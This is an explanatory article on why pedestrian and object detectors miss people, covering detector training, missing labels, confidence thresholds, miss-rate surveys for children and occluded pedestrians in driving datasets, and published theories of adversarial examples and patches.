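# How shifts in learned image statistics make pedestrian and object detectors fail

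## What a detector learns when it learns to find people

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class, such as person or car, and a score. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to find people in camera footage. Many detectors in use belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry.

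Detectors sometimes miss a person in plain view, and people have found ways to cause this deliberately. A popular explanation is that the detector never learned what a person is. Simon Weckert, who designed a shirt meant to hide its wearer from video surveillance, gives this explanation in Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*. He says AI systems "learned what humans statistically look like in millions of training images", and that this is exactly where the machine is weak.

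Anyone can check that a detector learns only from examples by looking at how it is trained. The claim that shifts in image statistics cause its failures needs separate evidence, because a detector that learned only from examples might still have picked up cues so reliable that they would fail only if the person were removed from the image.

A detector learns correlations between image features and labels from its training data, and these are its learned statistics. An input breaks the statistical model when those correlations lead the detector to a wrong answer, though the model itself does not change.

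### Training on labelled boxes

Detectors are trained on photographs in which human annotators have drawn a box around each object and picked its class from a fixed list. COCO, the standard benchmark, has 80 classes and about 118,000 training images. The label for each person consists of four coordinates and a class number, with no information about people having legs or possibly stepping off a kerb. The dataset's labelling rules determine who or what counts as a person. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé mention in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that annotators of the common datasets boxed even a hand as a person.

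The network turns an image into boxes and scores by passing it through layers of arithmetic, with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. At first the outputs are useless. A formula, the loss, measures how far they lie from the annotators' boxes. A procedure known as backpropagation then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

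new weight = old weight − learning rate × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

The cycle repeats over the whole dataset many times. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) trained the original YOLO for about 135 passes through PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes. They had already trained most of the network's layers for about a week to classify whole photographs, without boxes.

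The original YOLO divides an image into a 7 × 7 grid, and each cell predicts two boxes, for a total of 98. Each box has a confidence value. If the centre of an object falls in the cell, the target for that value is the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the annotator's box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Otherwise, the target is zero. Training minimises a loss that adds up the squared errors in box position, box size, confidence and class.

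In a photograph of one pedestrian, nearly all of the 98 boxes have a confidence target of zero. Redmon and colleagues found that the empty cells could overpower the few that contained objects, so they halved the weight of confidence errors in empty boxes and multiplied the weight of position and size errors by five. The imbalance is larger in newer models. YOLO26 computes 8,400 candidate boxes for an image of 640 × 640 pixels, and even the less strict of its two training schemes matches each object to at most ten of them.

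"Empty" here means only that no annotator drew a box. The usual rule, described in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* (2018), counts a region as a positive example if its overlap with a labelled box exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, and as a negative example otherwise. If the annotators overlook a pedestrian, the detector is therefore trained to treat that pedestrian as background.

We can calculate the size of that error for detectors that use cross-entropy, a loss that most later models apply to their class scores. Let p be the score for "person" at some location, and let the target y be 1 if the location matches a labelled box and 0 if it does not. The loss is −log p in the first case and −log(1 − p) in the second. In both cases, its slope with respect to the raw output from which the network computes p is p − y. Suppose the network gives a real person a score of 0.8. If that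 person has a box, the slope is −0.2, and training raises the score. If the box is missing, the slope is 0.8, which is four times as large and makes training lower the score.

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, show photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO in which people have no bounding box. To measure the harm from missing boxes, they deleted boxes at random from the two datasets and trained Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, on the rest. Accuracy fell as the share of deleted boxes grew. Removing whole images reduced accuracy less than deleting the same number of boxes from across all the images. A shortage of examples cannot explain that difference, which more likely comes from the unboxed objects left in the images, because training treats them as background.

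The effect looks small when the datasets keep all their original boxes. Yang and colleagues wrote a loss that treats unlabelled regions as unknown, and it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on PASCAL VOC and 0.3 on COCO.

Some designs also tolerate missing boxes better than others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, consider two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN more robust than one-pass models. *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection* offers a reason. The proposal stage trains on a small random sample of background regions, perhaps 128 out of hundreds of thousands, which seldom includes an unlabelled pedestrian. The classifying stage is less protected because the proposals that reach it do cover such people.

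A detector can learn nothing from a labelled person if the figure is small enough. The finest grid in a standard YOLO model has points 8 pixels apart, so a box narrower than that may contain none of them. Jocher and colleagues point out that under the matching rule of earlier models, such an object gets no positive example and contributes nothing to the loss. YOLO26 enlarges tiny boxes for matching and uses the true box for everything else.

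### What the layers respond to

A YOLO model has three stages, called the backbone, neck and head in *YOLO Architecture Explained*, a guide by Ultralytics, which maintains the current versions. The backbone extracts features from the image. The neck merges coarse and fine features so that the model has some context for both large and small objects. The head turns the merged features into boxes and scores.

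Deeper layers of the backbone have lower resolution and more abstract features. An early layer works on a few neighbouring pixels at a time, so it can respond only to local features such as an edge or a change of colour. Later layers combine those responses over larger areas. Weckert describes a progression from edges, contrasts and texture gradients to the head-and-shoulders silhouette, the proportions of limbs to torso and the unbroken outline of a body against its background.

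This designer's description is plausible, but nobody wrote those parts into the network, and they are hard to identify there. Thys and colleagues say only that the lower layers contain basic filters and the higher layers contain abstract features, and they call it very hard to understand exactly why a network classifies an image of a person as a person.

A detector can learn any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with being human. This part of Weckert's first claim follows from the training procedure. Redmon and colleagues note that YOLO takes the entire image as input and so encodes context along with appearance. If most people in the training photographs stand on pavements, a pavement becomes weak evidence for a person.

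### From raw outputs to a reported person

In the older YOLO models, two separate numbers decide whether a box counts as a person. The objectness score is the estimated probability that the box contains any object at all. The class score is the probability that the object is a person, given that there is one. The detector multiplies them:

score for "person" = objectness × class score

(In the original YOLO, the objectness term also includes the expected overlap with the true box, so a badly placed box scores lower.) The detector then drops every box that scores below a confidence threshold, which the operator sets. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms.

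The remaining boxes usually include several that overlap on the same person. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of that class whose overlap with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the boxes still left. In a crowd, it may also delete the box of someone half hidden behind another person, because the two people's boxes can overlap by more than the limit.

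A detector might give a pedestrian an objectness of 0.90 and a class score of 0.95, for a product of 0.855. That exceeds 0.4, the reference threshold in the experiments of Thys and colleagues, so the detector reports a person. If a change in the image lowers objectness to 0.35 and the class score to 0.90, the product falls to 0.315 and the detector no longer reports the person.

The class score hardly moved. If it had been the only number to change, the product would have been 0.81, far above the threshold. A high class score can occur with a low objectness score because Redmon and colleagues count class errors only in cells that contain an object, so the class score never learns to mark a region as empty. Only the objectness score learns to do that, and anything that lowers it can make the detector miss a person, whatever the person looks like.

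Whether a detector misses a person depends on both the score it gives him and the threshold for reporting a detection. Ultralytics uses a threshold of 0.25 in its example settings for YOLOv8, so a person scored at 0.315 is reported under those settings but would be missed at any threshold above 0.315.

This arithmetic applies to detectors with a separate objectness score, such as YOLO versions 1 to 5, the example given in Ultralytics' *Detection Head*. Some newer models, including YOLO26, have no objectness score to multiply by. Each YOLO26 candidate consists of four box values and an independent score for each class, and a region counts as background when all 80 class scores are low. YOLO26 also trains a second set of outputs with a single match per object, which makes duplicate removal unnecessary. Jocher and colleagues present those outputs as the default, but Ultralytics' current software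 still removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression unless the user turns it off.

Transformer detectors reach a similar result in a different way. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, called DETR. It produces a fixed number of predictions, many more than there are objects in a typical image. During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one prediction, choosing the set of pairs that match best overall in class and position. The remaining predictions are trained to output "no object". Because only one prediction can be matched to each person, the model learns to avoid duplicates and doesn't need a separate step to remove them.

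DETR's attention layers relate every part of the image to every other, so context from anywhere in the scene can affect a score. But as with other detectors, if a prediction lands on a pedestrian without a box, its training target is "no object", so the model learns from missing boxes as well as from the boxes themselves.

The two lines are now merging. Sapkota and Karkee (2025) write in *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a review last revised in September 2026, that the larger models of the forthcoming YOLO27 use transformer decoding, while the small ones remain convolutional.

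### Losing a person, and counting the losses

A person can drop out of the results in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

- No box: none of the candidates fits the person closely enough to count, or duplicate removal has deleted the one that did.
- Wrong class: a box fits and passes the threshold, but its label is "dog" or "suitcase". A program that asks only for people will ignore it, whereas a car that brakes for any obstacle might not.
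- Below threshold: a box fits and "person" is its leading class, but the score is too low. The pedestrian in the example above belongs here.

A screen that shows only the reported boxes doesn't reveal whether a missed pedestrian had a box that scored below the threshold or no box at all. The raw candidates show which happened. This matters because lowering the threshold brings back the pedestrian whose box scored 0.315, but doesn't help detect someone whom no candidate fits.

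The standard metrics do not distinguish between these cases. Recall is the share of real people that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. A box is correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the annotator's box reaches a set level, often 0.5. If a set of images contains 100 people and the detector reports 90 boxes, of which 80 are correct, recall is 0.80, the miss rate is 0.20 and precision is about 0.89.

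Each threshold gives one pair of recall and precision. Average precision (AP) summarises these pairs as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. COCO's version also averages over a series of overlap levels from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalises loose boxes. Jocher and colleagues report scores between 40.9 and 57.5 for the YOLO26 models. In a benchmark comparison, *YOLO26* (2026) lists the largest version of RF-DETR, a current transformer detector, at 59.9. The preliminary figure for the largest YOLO27 model is 60.4 at the same image size as YOLO26.

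AP depends on how the boxes rank against one another, not on the size of their scores, so it may not reflect changes that matter for evasion. If a change to the images halved every score, AP would stay the same, but a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.4 would miss every person who originally scored below 0.8. Recall at a stated threshold is closer to what an operator experiences, but it can't be worked out from AP alone.

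### Accident and adversary

All of these figures come from test images, which a benchmark usually draws from the same pool as its training images. Distribution shift is any difference between the images a detector trained on and those it processes in use. Much of it is accidental, such as fog, a new camera, or a person lying in the road. Fog does not depend on the detector's weights, and nobody selected it for its effect. It may hurt one model badly and another hardly at all.

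Some of the correlations the original YOLO learned survived a drastic change of style, but others failed when a familiar object took an unfamiliar shape. Redmon and colleagues trained it on photographs and tested it on artwork, where it beat two rival methods by a wide margin. Yet it had trouble with objects in unusual proportions or configurations.

An adversary chooses the input because of what it does to the detector. The most thorough way is to run training in reverse, so to speak. Thys and colleagues freeze all the weights and use backpropagation to adjust the pixels of a printed pattern, an adversarial patch, until the score for the people behind it falls. In symbols, with s for the score, x for the image and δ for the change, the adversary looks for

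the minimum of s(x + δ) over every permitted δ

where "permitted" might mean any pattern that fits on a sheet of cardboard. Someone who puts on an odd costume on a hunch is an adversary as well, but has done no search, and the result may resemble an accident more than an optimised patch. An optimised patch also lies outside the training distribution, so it is tempting to file it under distribution shift and stop there. That would hide the difference in how people arrive at it. Fog is one draw from the conditions of the world, while a patch may be the worst of many thousands of candidates.

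Ordinary test accuracy measures neither, because it is an average over images that resemble the training set, and rare conditions barely affect an average. If one person in a thousand in the test images is lying down, a detector that misses all the people lying down loses only a tenth of a percentage point of recall. Years of competition on one benchmark add to the problem. *RF-DETR* (2025) argues that current architectures and training schedules are tailored to COCO, and recommends more varied test sets to guard against overfitting.

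More varied test sets would help with accidental failures but would do little about an adversary, because an adversarial image does not exist until someone searches for one that fools a particular detector. Thys and colleagues observe that a typical test set contains nothing designed to fool the model. If a detector finds 95% of pedestrians on such a set, we still can't tell whether it would find most pedestrians behind an optimised patch or none of them.

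## Labels, counts and missed pedestrians in driving datasets

The statistical explanation can be tested without an adversary. If a detector finds people through correlations in its training data, it should also miss ordinary people who seldom appear in that data or who appear there under another label. Driving datasets allow this test because their makers publish the labels and several research teams have counted which pedestrians detectors miss.

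### Who counts as a pedestrian

The company nuTonomy, now Motional, recorded the nuScenes dataset in Boston and Singapore. Its 1,000 scenes last 20 seconds each and come from cars with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Annotators sorted the objects into 23 classes. In the original naming scheme, seven of these are kinds of pedestrian: adult, child, construction worker, police officer, wheelchair, stroller and personal mobility, which covers devices such as electric scooters.

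*nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, defines a standard detection task with only 10 classes. The task merges four of the seven pedestrian classes into one and labels the other three "void". The counts below come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the makers' figures.

| Original class | Boxes | Class in the detection task |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | pedestrian |
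| Construction worker | 9,161 | pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | pedestrian |
| Police officer | 727 | pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | void |
| Wheelchair | 503 | void |
| Personal mobility | 395 | void |
| Car | 493,322 | car |
| Motorcycle | 12,617 | motorcycle |
| Bicycle | 11,859 | bicycle |

According to the supplement to *nuScenes*, the mapping merges similar classes and removes classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Applying these rules takes judgement. Police officers have fewer boxes than strollers but stay in the task because the makers considered them similar enough to other pedestrians. Pushable objects, such as shopping trolleys and bins, are void despite having 24,605 boxes.

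The counts also make the rare classes look more varied than they are. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators labelled two frames per second. An object that stays in view for a whole 20-second scene therefore produces about 40 boxes, so the 503 wheelchair boxes could come from as few as 13 wheelchairs.

After the merger, children make up 0.9% of the pedestrian boxes, so a detector that missed every child would lose less than one percentage point of pedestrian recall. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, object to the standard benchmark because adults dominate the pedestrian score. COCO is coarser still, with one class for people of every age and none for wheelchairs, so its labels can't be used to count the children or wheelchair users a detector trained on.

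Datasets other than nuScenes have the same shortage. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people in six driving datasets and found children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility devices extremely underrepresented. They included only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 6,000 pixels, so that annotators could judge attributes such as age. This limit excludes children at some distances where it would include adults, so the true share of children is probably somewhat higher than they found.

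### Ignored, or learned as background

The effect of a "void" label on a detector depends on how the training program handles it. If the program ignores the labeled region, the detector learns nothing from it but may still detect a wheelchair user who resembles other pedestrians. If the program only deletes the box, training treats the wheelchair user as background, just as it would a person the annotators missed.

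The *nuScenes* supplement describes special treatment only for bicycle racks. The evaluation ignores them, and the team removed the lidar points inside them before training one of its baseline detectors. mmdet3d, an open-source codebase for training 3D detectors, converts original names to detection classes with a list that has no entry for wheelchairs, strollers or personal mobility devices. It gives any box outside the ten classes the label −1. A later step still has to exclude the region from the loss. If that step discards the box instead, training treats the wheelchair user as background.

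The same problem affects scoring, because an evaluation that doesn't also ignore wheelchairs counts a false alarm whenever a detector reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian.

Training on wheelchair users as background could lead the detector to count a seat and large wheels beneath a person as evidence against a pedestrian, because those features would appear almost only in regions where the correct answer is "no pedestrian". A head and shoulders would still count in favour, because about 220,000 boxes support that association and fewer than 2,000 void boxes weaken it. This possibility follows from the training rule, but only an experiment could show how large the effect is.

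Technical filters remove the boxes of other pedestrians. Fong and colleagues discarded every box without a lidar or radar point in it, since such objects are probably hidden or far away. mmdet3d keeps only boxes with at least one lidar point. One of the camera-based baselines in *nuScenes* also excluded objects more than 50 metres away and those less than 40% visible. Pedestrians removed by these filters still appear in the images, without labels, if the camera can see them.

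### Riders and their machines

nuScenes marks each bicycle or motorcycle as "with rider" or "without rider" rather than giving riders their own class. The data card lists 7,331 with a rider and 17,345 without, so about 70% of the labelled cycles have no rider.

mmdet3d doesn't determine this attribute from the rider's appearance. It marks a bicycle or motorcycle as "with rider" if its predicted speed exceeds 0.2 metres per second, and as "without rider" otherwise. A motorcyclist waiting at a red light would therefore come out as an empty motorcycle.

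Other datasets treat the rider as a kind of person. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, CityPersons, a collection of street images mostly from German cities, has separate categories for pedestrians, riders, sitting persons and people in unusual postures. EuroCity Persons, which covers 12 European countries, separates pedestrians from cyclists and other riders. BDD100K, from the United States, groups riders with persons and motorcycles with vehicles. COCO has classes for persons and motorcycles but none for riders.

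A detector trained on one of these labeling schemes can place a box correctly but give it the wrong label under another. The schemes are also awkward to apply to someone who is with a vehicle but not riding it, such as the woman pushing a bicycle in the fatal 2018 Tempe crash. Annotators following the nuScenes rules would presumably label her as a pedestrian and the bicycle as having no rider.

### Whom detectors miss

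*Bias Behind the Wheel*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), is the largest survey of age, sex and skin tone covered here. They ran eight pretrained detectors, four for many kinds of object and four specialised for pedestrians, on images from CityPersons, BDD100K and EuroCity Persons, treating the day and night halves of EuroCity Persons as separate datasets. Two annotators labelled 19,524 people as adults and 591 as children, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. Everyone in the sample was at least 50 pixels tall, with little or nothing in front of them. The table gives miss rates in per cent, averaged over the eight detectors.

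| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8 | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 43.9 | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 20.3 | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 21.5 | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Light skin | 30.2 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark skin | 29.7 | 27.2 | 44.0 |

Li and colleagues describe the miss rate for children as 20.14% higher than for adults, but this figure is the difference in percentage points between 43.89% and 23.75%. In relative terms, the children's rate was 85% higher. Every detector missed children more often than adults, and the ratio of the two miss rates was largest for some of the most accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN, for example, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children.

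The overall figure of 20 points probably understates the gap between children and adults, which was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night. The published rates imply that about 26% of the adults were in night images, compared with about 12% of the children, so darkness raised the adults' overall miss rate more. The night figure for children is less certain than the others because it comes from only about 70 children.

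The average differences by sex and skin tone were small and not statistically significant. At night, however, the eight detectors missed women 3.4 percentage points more often than men, and the difference was significant for six of them.

An earlier study found the same pattern for age on a much smaller sample. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled 589 boxes in the INRIA Person Dataset, a set of urban photographs, and compared 33 detection methods. Miss rates were higher for children than for adults with 27 of the methods, including all of the best 24. The average difference was 4 percentage points across all 33 methods and 7 points across the best 24. But only about 41 of the boxes (7%) showed children. All the methods were tested on the same boxes, so a few difficult pictures could have skewed many of the results.

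*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) looked at pose and occlusion instead of age. Their sample was far larger, with 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, all more than 60 pixels tall. They computed the position of legs and elbows from marked joints and tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12.

Hidden legs raised the miss rate most. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 21.1 points higher for people with a hidden hip, knee or ankle, 12.2 points higher for hidden shoulders and arms, and 4.7 points higher for a hidden head. A parked car usually hides several lower joints at once, so the first figure reflects the loss of much of the lower body. Pose mattered less. The miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with straight, closed legs than for people in a walking stance. It was 3.0 points higher for people seen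 from the side than for people facing the camera, and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind.

The small general-purpose YOLOv12 missed 19.8% of people at a confidence threshold of 0.25 but only 5.9% at a threshold of zero. For about 70% of the people missed at 0.25, the model produced a suitable box but scored it below the threshold.

### Does rarity cause the misses?

Detectors miss children more often in all the surveys, and children are rare in driving datasets by count. Several of the same results don't fit a simple rule that detectors miss children because they are rare.

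In the sample of Khoshkdahan and colleagues, rarer poses and orientations were not always harder to detect. Straight elbows were three times as common as bent ones, yet the detectors missed people with straight elbows 4.9 percentage points more often. People seen from behind were the least common of the three orientation groups and the easiest to detect. Closed legs were less common than a walking stance and were missed more often. These proportions describe the test images, but the detectors had trained on other datasets. The proportions there may have been different, although it would be surprising if straight elbows were uncommon.

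Li and colleagues didn't label skin tone in the European datasets because they found so few dark-skinned people in them. Three of the pedestrian detectors they tested, ALFNet, CSP and MGAN, were also used by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, in versions trained on one of those datasets, CityPersons. If Li and colleagues used the same versions, that training included few dark-skinned people. Yet none of the three missed dark-skinned people significantly more often in the American images.

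The statistical explanation can accommodate these results if the number of examples with an attribute matters less than whether people with that attribute show the cues the detector relies on. In a clothed figure 50 or 100 pixels tall, skin covers a small area, and its colour doesn't change the outline. Arms held straight against the body may make the outline less distinctive, even if the pose is common. A wheelchair changes the whole lower half of the figure. This version of the explanation is harder to refute because doing so requires knowing which cues a detector uses, and we can't learn that by counting labels.

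Training data influences which people a detector misses. Khoshkdahan and colleagues gave the small YOLOv12 extra training on CityPersons and tested it again. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap between closed legs and a walking stance fell from 12.6 points to 6.8, while the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5. The network's design did not change, so the new images must have changed which poses were harder to detect.

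### Separating rarity from size

Children are also smaller than adults, and detectors have trouble with small figures. For a person facing a simple camera, the height in the image is

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 30 metres is 57 pixels tall in the image, and a child of 1.1 metres is 37 pixels tall. A minimum of 50 pixels, as in the survey by Li and colleagues, would keep the adult and exclude the child. This reduces the effect of size but doesn't remove it, because the remaining children can still be smaller on average than the adults. Li and colleagues found this in their data, and suggest small boxes as a likely reason for the detection gap between children and adults. Brandão also used only near, mostly visible people, but the children in that sample may still be smaller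 on average too.

Li and colleagues varied the proportion of children in one analysis by randomly removing adults from the test images until only 20% of the adults were left. The gap stayed about the same. This shows that the gap doesn't depend on the mix of people in the test, but because the detectors had already finished training, it doesn't show whether the rarity of children in the training data matters.

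Khoshkdahan and colleagues controlled for size more directly by repeating their analysis on people taller than 110 pixels. Every difference between poses stayed in the same direction, and the average gaps changed by less than 1.5 points. Size therefore doesn't explain the pose results. They had no age labels, so it's still unclear whether size explains the gap between children and adults.

Separating the two causes would require changing the training data. Researchers could train copies of one detector on image sets in which children make up 1%, 10% or 50% of the pedestrians, keeping the number of people and the spread of box heights the same. They would then test every copy on children and adults matched for pixel height, visibility and lighting. If size causes the gap, it should disappear among matched people whatever the training set, whereas a gap caused by rarity should shrink as the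 share of children in training grows. If the gap remained among matched people even when children were common in training, that would suggest something else about children causes it, such as their proportions or the way they move.

An easier first step would be to compare the children in Li and colleagues' images with adults of the same pixel height, which anyone can do because the labels are published. This would control for size, but it would not separate the effect of rarity from the effects of posture and proportions.

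### What happens when rare classes get more data

The closest evidence comes from 3D detectors that must name the rare classes separately. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* covers 18 of the original nuScenes classes, including child and stroller. Simply training on all of them doesn't solve the problem. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), an earlier paper on the same task, plain retraining gave an AP of 0.1 for both children and strollers. Within 30 metres of the car, CCF (2026), one of the newer systems that Ma and colleagues tested, reaches an AP of 88.8 for adults and 8.1 for children.

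Ma and colleagues' own method combines a lidar detector with a camera detector, and does much better.

| AP of the combined method | Within 30 m | Beyond 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.2 | 63.9 |
| Child | 37.0 | 1.5 |
| Stroller | 42.0 | 40.5 |

Small size in the image can't easily explain why nearby children score lower than distant adults. By the formula above, a 1.1-metre child less than 19 metres away appears taller in the image than a 1.7-metre adult more than 30 metres away.

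But a system can have a low AP for "child" even if it detects the children, because reporting a child as an adult also lowers that AP, although a car should brake for either. Ma and colleagues found that the rare kinds of pedestrian were most often confused with adults. When they replaced the camera detector's output with perfect boxes and labels, the average AP for the rarest classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6, which suggests that the lidar detector had already located most of these objects and that recognising them was harder. Merging children with adults, as the standard task does, hides these mistakes, but it may also help detectors find children by using what they learn about adults.

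Extra training data helped the rare classes most. When Ma and colleagues added images from outside nuScenes, the average rose from 16.9 to 23.5 for classes with fewer than 5,000 examples, and from 78.8 to 79.8 for classes with more than 50,000. This fits the rarity explanation, but the common classes had less room to improve, and the new images brought more variety of every kind. Their experiments used nuImages as one source of additional images. According to Fong and colleagues, the makers of nuImages chose about three quarters of its images because an existing detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes, bad weather and night scenes.

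Repeating the same few examples seems a poor substitute for new ones. Ma and colleagues report that an earlier method showed rare objects more often during training and pasted copies of them into other scenes. The method improved detection of moderately rare classes such as bicycles but had no significant effect for strollers.

A newer dataset could support a direct test on people with mobility aids. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a university car park in Montréal and labelled about 28,000 images. They fine-tuned seven COCO-pretrained detectors on these images and compared their accuracy across nine pedestrian categories. The best, YOLOX, reached an mAP of 49.5.

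That score doesn't show how many fewer wheelchair users the detectors missed after the further training, because it combines failures to find a person with confusions between categories, such as someone pushing an empty wheelchair and someone pushing an occupied one. The volunteers were also graduate students who don't use mobility aids, and all the filming took place on one day. Still, the images could be used to count missed wheelchair users before and after the extra training, with all nine categories treated as "person". To separate the effect of wheelchairs from that of the car park, a second copy of each detector would need to train only on images of people without mobility aids in the same place.

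## Theories of why a changed image changes the answer

A detector fails from missing evidence when the cues that normally signal a class are absent or distorted. For example, it might miss a wheelchair user because the walking legs that usually signal a pedestrian are absent. A detector can also fail from misleading evidence, when the image contains cues that it has learned to count against the class. It might miss the same wheelchair user because it has learned to count large wheels against a pedestrian.

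### A toy sum of evidence

Suppose a detector adds up its evidence for "person" as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a person is there divided by the probability that nobody is. A total of z then corresponds to the probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The sum starts at −3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.05, because most places in an image contain no people. Each cue then raises or lowers the sum. The values in this table are invented.

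| Evidence | Person in plain view | Outline and limbs hidden | Pattern added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Outline | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Limbs | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Street context | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pattern | 0 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Total | +2 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector reports the person in plain view and misses the person in both other cases. It would still report the person if only one cue were lost, because the probability is 0.50 with only the limbs hidden and 0.38 with only the outline hidden.

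Different causes can produce the same score. A sheet of cardboard that hid the outline and carried a pattern worth −1 would also bring the total to −1.5. Hiding every cue in favour of a person can lower the total only to its starting value of −3, but misleading evidence can lower it further, even when the whole body is visible.

In the driving datasets, hidden legs seem to affect detection by removing evidence of a pedestrian, since a parked car rarely has a pattern that counts as evidence against one. The wheelchair could affect detection in either way.

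Real detectors combine thousands of features, and the weight of one can depend on the others, so they contain no such table. The sum also doesn't explain where a cue worth −3.5 could come from, since hardly any training photograph contains an adversarial patch. Most proposed answers come from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered, often invisibly, to make a model mislabel them.

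### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the image, w the weights and η the change to the image, the new output is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

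An adversary who may change each input value by at most ε does the most damage by moving every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n input values and weights of average size m, the output moves by ε × m × n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of values, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values. Suppose the adversary changes each value by one brightness level out of 255, a change nobody would notice. An average weight size of only 0.0007 is then enough to move the toy sum by 3.5.

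Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the expected effect of such changes is zero. If all the weights were equally large and each value moved up or down at random, the typical shift would be 3.5 divided by the square root of 1,228,800, or about 0.003. On this theory, the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

For a deep network, the adversary uses backpropagation to find how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moves every value one step in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. The simplest model they tried it on was logistic regression, a linear model that uses the formula for p above. They trained it to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing pixel values by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although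 people can still read such digits. Changes of up to the same size made a deeper network, trained on all ten digits, mislabel 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Training on random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes hardly helped, and the networks still mislabelled between 86% and 90% of the adversarial images. Adversarial training, which includes such images in the training set with their correct labels, reduced the error to 17.9%.

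The linear explanation does not fit real networks well. Many of them are piecewise linear, meaning they are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible images but change slope at the borders. If the explanation were literally true, a photograph and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that a path towards the adversarial image crosses more borders than a path in a random direction.

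That refutes the literal version of the theory, but many aligned changes can still add up if most slopes keep their sign along the path. The one-step attack would be unlikely to succeed so often if the slopes at the start of the path did not help predict the slopes along the rest of it.

The number of input dimensions may matter by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) presents experimental evidence that high-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples easier to produce. But neither the number of dimensions nor linearity explains why the weights point in a particular direction, or what in the training data caused them to.

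### Features that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trace the weights to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every image. Features that are useful but not robust are fragile, because they help on ordinary images but an adversary can make them point to the wrong class.

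Ordinary training rewards usefulness and ignores robustness, so a network will use faint textures that people can't see if they predict the label. To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph, of a dog for example, and chose another class, such as cat.
2. They altered the pixels slightly until a trained network classified the picture as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
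3. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the wrong class at random for each picture. In another, they gave every picture of a given class the same wrong label. The table gives percentage accuracy on the ordinary test photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from a restricted version of the larger ImageNet.

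| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random wrong class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
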